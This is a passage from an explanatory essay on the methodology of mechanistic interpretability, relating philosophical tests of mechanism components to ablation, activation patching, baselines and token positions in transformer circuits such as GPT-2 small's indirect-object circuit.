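- Stimulation: stimulating the part produces the output.
- Activation: when the input leads to the output, the part is active.
- Matching: the activity that the researcher silences or stimulates is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity recorded in the activation test.

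The matching requirement exists because strong stimulation can produce effects that normal activity never does. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and driving the neuron hard enough can kill it, but no amount of brushing will. Similarly, a researcher who multiplies an attention head's output by twenty may get the model to name someone, but this doesn't show what the attention head does at its usual strength.

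### Criticism of the revised test

Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised test can include parts but not exclude them. Craver and colleagues accept that a real component may fail it, so failing the test does not show that a part lies outside the mechanism. In the table, the test could confirm Head A but not rule out Head B. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to say that a circuit contains only the relevant heads.

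Baumgartner and Casini also show that a part can meet every requirement without ever carrying the input's influence to the output. Their example is abstract, but a model could have the same structure. Suppose a head responds to the repeated name only in long prompts, and its output affects the answer only in short prompts, where something else activates it. Recordings on long prompts will show the head responding, and silencing or stimulating it on short prompts will change the answer. The activity may also match in kind and strength. The head would then meet all four requirements, even though information about the repeated name never passes through it to the answer.

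As a remedy, they recommend an existing test for contributing causes, which is to hold the other routes fixed, change the input and see whether the output still changes. Activation patching can do this if the two prompts differ only in the names. The head in the example would fail this test at either prompt length. On long prompts its activation would change but the answer wouldn't, and on short prompts its activation wouldn't change.

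Another disagreement is about parts that stay the same while the behaviour happens. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, as a component of cycling. Pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can stimulate it to make the bicycle move. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the bracket is then between pedalling and moving in space and time, but not causally. If the bracket counts anyway, it is hard to see why gravity and the friction of the road don't. Counting only parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but the revised account can't use the bicycle as a boundary because it no longer defines a phenomenon as something a whole object does.

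The normalisation step is in much the same position as the bracket. By Baumgartner and Casini's reasoning it is a background condition, while Craver and colleagues could call it a component. A researcher who has named the network as the candidate system can admit the normalisation step without also admitting the power supply, but this only makes the step eligible to be a component. Since the two accounts differ, it seems safer to report the step separately, with the results of both tests, than to add it to a list of heads without comment.

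Baumgartner and Casini's last objection is that the revision makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, although Craver originally wanted to distinguish the two. This matters more to philosophers than to someone looking for attention heads. Circuit researchers want to find the steps between a prompt and its logits, whether the explanation is called constitutive or causal.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling, which defines the components of a behaviour as a set of its parts such that anything that changes the behaviour also changes at least one member of the set. The set must have no superfluous members, and the link must hold however many further causes researchers add to the analysis. The theory excludes the bracket and gives a definite standard for exclusion, but nobody can test every possible cause, so any verdict is provisional. Krickel adds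 that the theory defines when a set of parts makes up a behaviour but leaves unclear what makes any single part relevant.

### Whether the test presupposes the boundary

Kaplan hoped that experiments would show where the boundary lies. Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue that the experimenter must already know the boundary to interpret the results. The data from the people who had to keep their eyes still fit two descriptions. One is that eye movements are part of the copying process, so holding the eyes still directly changes both the process and one of its parts. The other is that the process takes place only in the brain, and holding the eyes still affects performance by changing what the brain receives. To choose between them, the experimenter must first decide whether eye movements belong to the process, which is what the experiment was meant to settle.

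The same problem is more obvious in the parthood condition, which Kaplan leaves out. Krickel shows that the condition is needed. Tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, so each can change the other, but neither is part of the other. She argues that keeping the condition doesn't favour either side, because being a part is necessary but not sufficient for being a component. Accepting that eye movements occur within the copying behaviour only makes them eligible for the test, whereas denying it would rule them out before the test.

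The chatbot's calculator passes the bottom-up test if a wrong result from it changes the answer, and it passes the top-down test because it stays idle when the user asks about history. Whether it is a component still depends on whether the candidate system includes the harness, and more ablations won't settle which system to study. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that such boundaries are a pragmatic matter, to be judged by criteria such as explanatory power and simplicity. Mutual manipulability is still useful for the narrower job of sorting the parts of a system that someone has already chosen.

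### Components of the task and components of the capacity

Even with the boundary fixed, some parts that seem irrelevant still pass the test. Krickel calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness. In the block-copying study, arm movements pass because people can't copy the pattern with their arms tied down, and they move their arms differently when the pattern changes. By the same reasoning, legs are components of finding one's way to a museum. Nobody thinks these examples show anything interesting about memory or navigation.

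Kaplan wanted to treat the arms as background conditions. Krickel disagrees, because arm movements help to explain how people copy blocks in this experiment, whereas a heartbeat does not. On her view, the arms are components of the copying but not of working memory, the capacity that the experiment is supposed to reveal. She therefore proposes that a part belongs to a capacity only if it is a component under every way of presenting the task and collecting the answer that still exercises that capacity. She calls such a part "behaviour unspecific". Arms fail this condition because people could instead say aloud where each block should go. It is unclear whether eye movements would fail it too. One could blindfold people and have them feel the pattern, but Krickel knows of no study that has tried this, and people might not be able to do it.

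The condition could change how researchers describe the IOI circuit. Suppose the prompt labelled the two people A and B and asked for a letter instead of a name. The name mover heads, if they can only copy names, would presumably no longer contribute, while the heads that detect the repeated name still might. Researchers would then describe the name movers as part of the mechanism for completing these particular sentences, and duplicate detection as part of a more general ability to track who has been mentioned.

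GPT-2 small might fail the version with letters, and then there would be no second mechanism to compare. The condition is also demanding, because a researcher has to check every version of the task to show that a part is not specific to one behaviour, while a single version that works without the part is enough to show that it is. There may also be no part that meets the condition. As Wu pointed out, a system that succeeds with one form of input may fail with another, so two versions of what looks like one task may share little machinery. In that case, the researcher may have found two capacities rather than one.

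### Parts that act before the behaviour is complete

Philosophers often say that causes come before their effects, whereas parts and wholes change at the same time. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, argues that mutual manipulability is inadequate if it identifies dependence only at a single moment. He prefers a reading on which the parts and the whole continuously influence each other over time, so that a cause can also be a component.

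A simultaneous reading is a problem even for one forward pass, because the S-inhibition heads run before the logits are computed. If the behaviour is just the set of logits, every head is an earlier cause and none is a component. Krickel avoids this by treating a behaviour as a process with phases. An early phase affects the part, the part affects a later phase, and the part belongs to the process as a whole. In IOI, the network's processing of the names affects the S-inhibition heads, which then affect the name movers and the logits. The heads are therefore components of the whole computation even though they are causes of its last step.

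Krickel's version fits a single forward pass better than Kirchhoff's, because later layers can't affect earlier ones during that pass. Continuous mutual influence is easier to find when a model writes a longer text. Each token affects later passes, which produce more tokens, so the text and the network's activity affect each other.

### When another part takes over

Ablation can give a misleading result when other parts compensate for the one removed. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that ablating the main name-mover heads reduced the logit difference by only about 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. Someone who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

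Craver and colleagues give a similar biological case as one reason a real component may fail the silencing test. A person has two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of blood plasma by itself, so removing one does not change the outcome.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly compensated, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads originate from dropout, but self-repair occurred even in models trained without it, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

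Baumgartner and Casini argued in 2025 that the kidneys don't need special treatment, because the test for contributing causes can handle them. The experimenter holds one kidney's contribution fixed and varies the other. The equivalent for IOI is to freeze the backup heads at their values in the intact model and then ablate the name movers. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 of a logit difference of 3.5, and the backups supply 2.8 when the name movers are gone. Ordinary ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.2. With the backups frozen, ablation lowers it by 3.0, the name movers' full contribution. Head B in the earlier table needs this check too, since its ablation might have changed nothing only because another head compensated.

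If the backup heads copy the name only after an ablation, they fail the top-down test in the intact model and are not components of its mechanism. They belong to the mechanism of the ablated model, which is a different candidate system.

### When a patch opens a route that the model does not use

Patching can also make an idle part look important. Networks often spread a piece of information across many units, so researchers sometimes patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, instead of a whole activation. One or more such directions span a subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

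A network with three units illustrates this. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it. One direction gives units 1 and 2 equal weight, and its value is their average. This value is 1.5 when the input is 3, and 2.5 when the input is 5. To patch this direction from the second run into the first, the researcher adds 1 to units 1 and 2.

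| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 3, direction patched from input 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output, but the direction appears to do so because the patched network gives exactly the output it would give for an input of 5. The patch succeeds because it moves unit 2 away from zero, which no input ever does. Makelov and colleagues found illusions of this kind in the IOI task and in the recall of facts. They don't reject the method, and they also report a successful case in IOI, where earlier circuit analysis had shown where to look.

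The direction in the example passes all four requirements of the revised mutual manipulability test. It varies with the input, changing it changes the output, and the patched average of 2.5 occurs naturally. The contributing-cause test that works for backup heads doesn't help here either, because holding everything else fixed while the direction responds to a new input is the experiment in the last row of the table.

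Patching the two units separately exposes the illusion. Changing unit 1 from 3 to 5 leaves the output at 3, because nothing reads unit 1. Patching unit 2 replaces zero with zero. Neither unit carries the input to the output, so their average can't do so in an unpatched run. In a real network, the researcher would split the direction into the portion that later layers can read and the portion they can't, and patch each separately. The matching requirement would also catch the problem if the researcher applied it to each portion as well as to the whole direction, because an average of 2.5 is normal for this network but a value of 1 in unit 2 is not.

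## Choosing the environment: prompts, fixed conditions and baselines

Ablation and patching compare two versions of a run and can find only the parts whose activity differs between them, so the choice of comparison determines which parts a researcher can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that register the language. Neither experiment finds the parts that make the model treat the sentence as a statement about a place, because their activity is the same for all three prompts.

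Each comparison corresponds to a question of the form "why this rather than that?" In the IOI task, comparing "Mary" with "John" means asking why the model predicts one name rather than the other. Comparing "Mary" with "the" also means asking why it predicts a name at all, and other parts of the network may be responsible for that.

### What each baseline removes

Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, whereas mean ablation removes only what varies across the averaged prompts. Patching from another prompt, which Miller and colleagues call resample ablation, replaces only what differs between the two prompts.

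Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every name and, when one of two names repeats, a further 3 to the other name. On the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the baselines have these effects:

| What replaces the head's output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to "the" | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
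| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over prompts with three unrelated names | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the prompt with the roles swapped | 2 | 5 | 0 | −3 |

Only zero ablation removes the head's general push towards names. A head that only added 2 to every name would show an effect under zero ablation but not under the other two baselines. Even that effect would disappear if the researcher measured only the gap between "Mary" and "John", since the head raises both equally. Explaining why the model outputs a name also requires comparing names with other words.

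In the last row, resampling reverses the preference, as it did when Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads. Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model left its accuracy at about a third, the same as guessing. Resampling from an athlete in a different sport lowered accuracy to zero, because the patched activations carried a signal for the wrong sport.

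An average also depends on which prompts go into it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) averages over general training text. Whether a name comes next varies a lot across such text, so ablating to this average would remove most of a push towards names, while an average over IOI-style prompts would keep it. The paper concedes that its test is weaker than causal scrubbing, which swaps in any activation the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It also claims that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching between prompts.

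The usual argument for resampling is that zeros and averages may be values the network never produces. If a unit is always either 1 or −1, its average of 0 is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason to use activations from real prompts. Random noise, another baseline, could also mislead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that noise in the prompt made the feed-forward blocks around layer 16 look central to recalling a fact, but this effect largely disappeared when the researchers replaced a word with a similar one instead.

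### How far the IOI score moves

In 2024 Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices affect published circuits. They define an ablation by six choices:

- Granularity is the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons.
- Component type is what the researcher intervenes on: a node (a part's output, as every later part receives it), an edge (the same output, as one later part receives it) or a complete path from input to output.
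- Value is the baseline.
- Token positions are the places in the text where the ablation applies.
- Direction is whether the researcher damages a normal run or repairs a run on an altered prompt.
- Set is whether the ablation covers the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The least obvious item on the list is direction, meaning whether a researcher damages components in a normal run or repairs them in a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the pair into "Prize". Damaging either one in a normal run breaks the completion. In a run on random words, repairing the neuron alone restores "Prize", but repairing the head alone has no effect because "Peace"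 is still missing. A researcher who used only repairs would therefore leave the head out of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues obtained their IOI score of 87 per cent by mean-ablating nodes at every position that their account did not name. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose, and with position-specific edges the median was well over 100 per cent. That last version tests the original claim most directly, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as edges at particular positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores, and some choices produced scores below zero.

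A circuit's score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real IOI prompts.

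A circuit can fit well on average but poorly on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A score can get that high when the full model barely separates the names. For example, a circuit difference of 2 and a full-model difference of 0.01 give a score of 20,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues argue that when a circuit is right on average but wrong on many prompts, its errors are partly cancelling out, and they ask researchers to report the worst case too.

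The circuit also did consistently better on one of the two name orders. The subject comes first in BABA prompts, such as the one about flowers ("John and Mary … John"), and the indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts ("Mary and John … John"). *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the two orders as separate datasets only because the names swap places, so a score for each position would mix the two names.

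The two name orders may also need separating because the model finds the name differently in each. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two distinct groups, one for each name order. Both groups use head 9.9, one of the name movers, but it receives very different signals in each. In the BABA prompts, other heads mark the indirect object as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. This can't work when the indirect object comes first, so the head then relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. If the descriptions are right, a single IOI circuit blends two ways of finding the name. In Pythia-160M the circuits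 grouped by the wording of the sentence instead, so the right way to divide the prompts depends on the model.

### An edge that belongs under only one baseline

Nobody knows GPT-2 small's true algorithm, so it is hard to tell which of these scores is correct. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from written programs. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x" at each position. For the string y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

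The model uses one feed-forward block and one attention head. The block marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the head averages these marks up to the current position. At the fourth character, the average is 2/4, or 0.5. The head also uses an edge directly from the input, but only to get each character's position.

Zero ablation of the edge destroys the position information. If the head then averaged over the whole string, it would output 0.4 everywhere, which is wrong at four of the five positions. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit. If the researcher instead resamples the edge from another string, z, w, w, y, x, the letters change but the head receives the same positions as before, so its output is identical. On this test the edge does not belong to the circuit. Replacing the edge with a separate average for each position would give the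 same result as resampling, while an average across positions would destroy the information, as zero ablation does.

This had caused a misunderstanding. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had tested three search algorithms on X-Proportion. The algorithms used resampling but were judged against the zero-ablation circuit, so they seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on edges and compared all three with the resampling circuit, which all three recovered perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a circuit until someone has also decided whether working out positions is part of the task. The model needs the edge in either case, but the edge is a component if working out positions is part of the task and a background condition if it isn't.

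### One head, two descriptions

A narrow set of prompts can also produce a correct but misleading description of what a part does. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the right name, and called them negative name movers. It seemed odd that training would produce such heads. But in IOI prompts the right name always occurs earlier in the sentence, so the prompts can't show whether these heads lower the logit of the right answer in particular or of any expected word that has already occurred.

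*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. It concluded that the head's main role is to suppress copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This reduces the model's errors on general text, but on IOI prompts it lowers the logit of the correct name.

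To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues compared two ablations. One replaced the head's direct effect on the output with an average. The other removed everything except copy suppression: it kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and only the portion that lowered those same tokens' logits. They measured how far each ablation moved the model's probabilities, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and calculated

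share explained = 1 − (shift when copy suppression is kept ÷ shift when the whole effect is averaged out)

With shifts of 0.023 and 0.100, for example, the share would be 77 per cent. The actual result was 76.9 per cent, rising to 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where the head mattered most. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2 per cent of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1 per cent, so the account describes the head's attention more completely than its output. Almost a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and the account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

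The wider description also explains some of the self-repair in the IOI task. When researchers ablate the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so these heads suppress it less. This accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair, which would be hard to understand if the heads simply opposed correct answers.

### Testing circuits on other prompts

Testing a circuit on new prompts can show that the circuit itself is faulty, as well as that its description is too narrow. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the IOI circuit on sentences in which both names occur twice, and the circuit did better than the full model. In the full model, the S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second mentions of the two names. The ablation used to test the circuit cuts this head off from every token except the second mention of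 the subject, so in the circuit the head suppresses mainly the subject. This creates a shortcut that the full model doesn't have. The original prompts couldn't reveal it because only one name repeats in them.

More recent circuits have had mixed results on new prompts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit scored 83 per cent on its original sentences and between 81 and 88 per cent on most altered versions, and it also worked with new subjects and verbs. It failed when an adverb followed the distracting noun. Activations from more complex sentences worked when patched into simple ones, but activations from simple sentences did not work in more complex ones.

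*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched for circuits again after rewording the instructions that ask a model to rate something. In one case, the old and new circuits shared 74.9 per cent of their combined edges. Circuits from two random halves of the original data shared 65 to 70 per cent, so this rewording changed the circuit no more than using a different half of the data did. In one comparison where the prompt's field labels also changed, the overlap was 39 to 56 per cent, depending on how many edges the researchers kept.

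Whether a model uses the same circuit across prompt formats can also predict its behaviour. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) checked whether the circuit that models use for sums written in digits was also active when the same sums were written in words. Models almost always failed when they didn't use this circuit, and sometimes failed even when they did. The circuit seems to be necessary but not sufficient for solving the sums in both formats.

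A circuit is less impressive if it carries over to every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models and compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating another task's. For circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. Much of what looked like a circuit for IOI or addition was apparently needed for any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

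This result does not seem specific to zero ablation, which removes what the tasks have in common along with what distinguishes them. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and report that their conclusions hold. Ablating a large block that does both general and task-specific work will damage performance on several tasks, whichever baseline the researcher uses.

### System prompts and chat templates

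Experiments on chatbots usually hold some text fixed, such as a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared activations with and without 20 such prompts in 17 models. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity between the two sets of activations fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona changed 50.3 per cent of layers, formatting instructions 44.5 per cent, safety instructions 7.3 per cent and minimal prompts 4.9 per cent.

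These figures describe activations, so they don't directly show whether a circuit has changed. A circuit could stay the same despite a large change in activations it doesn't use, or it could be affected by a change too small to show up in an average over the layer. Still, a researcher who finds a circuit under the prompt "You are a Shakespearean actor" has good reason to test it again without that line before attributing it to the model in general.

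The chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, causes a similar problem when researchers compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The base model has no template, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave it plain text with different phrasing, then tested the tuned model with that phrasing too. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Matching the phrasing rules it out as an explanation for the gap, but the tuned model still had its template, so training and format could both have contributed. *As a Language Model* (2026) separates the two by switching the template on and off in the same model.

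### Matching the comparison to the question

The safest order is to write down the contrast first, then look for a comparison that changes it and as little else as possible. For the sentence about flowers, in which John is the subject, the choices could look like this. The first three comparisons adapt examples from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Question | Comparison | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
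| Which parts carry the identity or position of the indirect object? | Resample from "John and Mary … Mary" | The right name, and whether it comes first or second |
| Which parts carry its identity alone? | Resample from "Mary and John … Mary" | The right name, which still comes second |
| Which parts respond to a repeated name? | Resample from "John and Mary … Alice", or average over many such prompts | Whether any name repeats |
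| Why a name rather than another kind of word? | Zero ablation, or an average over general text, with names scored against other words | Everything that favours names, and possibly much else |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts for exploring and wide ones for confirming. A narrow difference shows what one part of the circuit responds to, but a researcher who claims to have the whole circuit should vary everything it is supposed to handle. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does part of this by finding circuits on one set of IOI prompts and testing them on others with distracting objects and places added. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that circuit research has largely been confined to the standard tasks because suitable pairs of prompts are hard to write for other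 tasks.

The choice of system prompt should also depend on the question. To explain how a particular assistant behaves, a researcher should use the assistant's own system prompt and name it in the claim. To explain what the network does in general, the researcher should vary the prompt or remove it.

Several results suggest a bad match. A circuit that beats the full model has probably lost something that normally opposes the answer, or gained a shortcut from the ablation. If scores differ between templates, the prompts may trigger two different mechanisms. Accuracy below chance after an ablation suggests that the baseline inserted a wrong answer instead of only removing the right one, as intended.

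The opposite problem is a baseline that removes too little, and a good score can hide it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) checks for this by including the fully ablated model in the score:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model and 3.0 for the circuit. Dividing the second by the first suggests that the circuit recovers 86 per cent of the behaviour. If the difference is still 2.5 with everything ablated, subtracting that baseline from both figures gives 0.5 ÷ 1.0, or 50 per cent. Most of the behaviour survived without any circuit, so the researcher needs a different baseline before drawing conclusions about the parts.

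### Whether the choice makes explanation arbitrary

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the task. Someone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name should ablate with zeros, and someone who takes that decision for granted should ablate with means. These are different questions, so it is not arbitrary that they have different answers. This responds to the objection that researchers can find whatever circuit they like, given that a score can move from below zero to above 100 per cent and an edge's inclusion can depend on the baseline. X-Proportion supports their argument, because three different algorithms found exactly the same circuit once the question was fixed.

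The reply doesn't cover every choice, though. Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average, but the question of why the model says "Mary" doesn't depend on whether that number is 50 or 100. The number is a measurement choice, like the order of averaging and dividing, and a researcher should show that the conclusion holds under reasonable alternatives. Seth and colleagues note that changing the ablation can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods, and their software reports several checks instead of one score. Researchers who write down their question before running several baselines also avoid most of the temptation to choose the question afterwards to fit the best score.

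Sometimes the baseline makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums with answers one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and learns to continue the pattern. Ablating the heads that add the extra one made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, means or values specific to each example. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) builds this kind of comparison into its method, testing a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions. Agreement between baselines is good evidence that a part matters for more than one contrast, but requiring it would be a mistake, because two baselines can give different answers that are both correct, as they do for X-Proportion's position edge.

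A method can depend on the researcher's choice of contrast even if it uses no comparison prompt. Franco and colleagues trace a circuit from a single forward pass, without patching or a second sentence, but each trace has to start from the parts that push the output in a direction the researcher chooses. If that direction is "Mary" minus "John", the trace again leaves out whatever raises both names equally.

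## Choosing layers and token positions within one forward pass

After choosing a system and a set of prompts, a researcher still has to decide which part of the forward pass to explain. A forward pass is ordered by depth, from the first layer to the last, and by position, from the first token to the last, so a temporal window needs both a starting layer and a starting token position.

When a model reads a prompt, it processes every token in the first layer, then every token in the second, and so on, so clock time follows layer depth. An attention head can't use anything from later tokens, so position limits which parts can influence which. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" has 13 tokens if each word and the comma count as one. GPT-2 small's 144 heads therefore act in 1,872 places, and a head may belong to the mechanism at only one of its 13 positions.

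Starting the window at a later layer leaves out different parts of the computation from starting it at a later token. If the window starts at layer 9, it includes name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) but leaves out S-inhibition head 8.6, although both act at the token "for". If the window covers all layers but starts at "for", it includes both heads and leaves out all computation at earlier tokens.

### Induction heads depend on an earlier head

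An induction head continues a repeated pattern. When a token comes up again, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's logit. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally".

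The model repeats "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in two steps, which happen at different tokens. At the first "Sally", some attention heads attend to the preceding "Aunt" and add information to Sally's vector that marks it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", heads in later layers have queries that match names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The mark makes "Sally" a good match, so these heads attend to it and copy the name towards the output. When Kamath and colleagues removed the mark from the keys that these heads use, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The marking has to happen in an earlier layer because each layer computes its keys before its own heads write their output.

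A window that starts at the second "Aunt" includes only the copying. It's true that the model output "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but this doesn't explain why it attended to that word. To include the marking at the first "Sally", the window has to start no later than that token.

This also affects the top-down half of the mutual manipulability test, in which a researcher turns the behaviour on and off and records the part. If the researcher does this by changing the prompt, the test can only assess parts at or after the first changed token. Suppose the researcher turns the behaviour off by changing the last word of the prompt from "Aunt" to "she". The marking heads' activity at the first "Sally" will stay the same, because it cannot depend on later text, so the heads will seem to fail the test. If the researcher changes the first "Aunt" instead, the marking can change and the heads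 can pass.

### Scoring a connection at each position

Automatic methods for finding circuits often give each edge one score for the whole prompt, then include it at every token position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* introduces a method that scores edges separately at each position.

The score estimates how much the output would change if the researcher patched that edge from another prompt. Patching every edge in turn would take too long, so the method uses an approximation:

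score ≈ (sender's output on the other prompt − sender's output on this prompt) · (gradient at the receiver's input)

The gradient is how fast the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, changes with each number in that input. If patching would raise the sender's output by 2 and the logit difference rises by 0.5 per unit, the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

This formula works when both parts are at the same token. To score connections between tokens, the method scores an attention head's query, key and value vectors separately. The output of a head at "for" depends on the query at "for" and on the key and value at each token up to "for". The method replaces one of these vectors with the corresponding vector from the other prompt, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. A high score for Mary's key means that the key affects where the head attends,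 while a high score for Mary's value means that the head copies useful information from that token.

Combining the scores from different positions into one number can change which edges look important. These invented scores show how:

| Edge | Score at each position | Sum | Sum ignoring signs | Largest, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100, −95 | 5 | 195 | 100 |
| B | +10 at five positions | 50 | 50 | 10 |
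| C | +100 at one position | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| D | +25 at five positions | 125 | 125 | 25 |

Summing effects across positions ranks edge A last, below B, although A has a large effect at two positions, a problem the paper calls cancellation. Summing absolute values fixes this but still ranks D above C, although D has no large effect at any position, which the paper calls overestimation.

Both problems occur in the IOI task on GPT-2 small. When the researchers selected the top 1 per cent of edges, letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1 per cent of the selection. As a control, they combined scores in the same way on different samples of the data, which changed only 3.9 per cent. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest single score. The two methods' selections differed by 17.5 per cent, against 3.6 per cent in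 the control. Among the top 10 per cent of edges, the difference was about 12 per cent in both comparisons, against just over 2 per cent in the controls.

A sum of 5 for edge A is a reasonable estimate of the effect of removing the edge at every position at once. An engineer who wants to delete the edge from the model needs that estimate. But the sum is the wrong number for explaining how the model produces a name, because it hides two large effects at different positions in the sentence.

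### Lining up sentences of different lengths

Position-specific scores are easy to average when every prompt has the same length and structure. Otherwise the fourth token may be a subject in one sentence and a verb in the next. The paper handles this with a schema, which divides each prompt into stretches of text with the same role. For example, the subject is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and might be "Black Plague" in another prompt, but both count as the same position.

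The method first scores the edges between individual tokens. It then sums the scores of edges that connect the same two stretches of tokens and averages the totals over the prompts. To build a circuit, it starts from the output at the last token and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score that connects to the circuit so far. It then maps the circuit back to the tokens of each prompt and ablates everything else. Because the sums keep the signs of the scores, positive and negative scores can still cancel within a long stretch.

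On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the older kind but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. These comparisons measured faithfulness by how often the circuit's most probable next token matched the full model's. Some reduction in size is expected, because the older method has to include an edge at every position even if the model only needs it at one.

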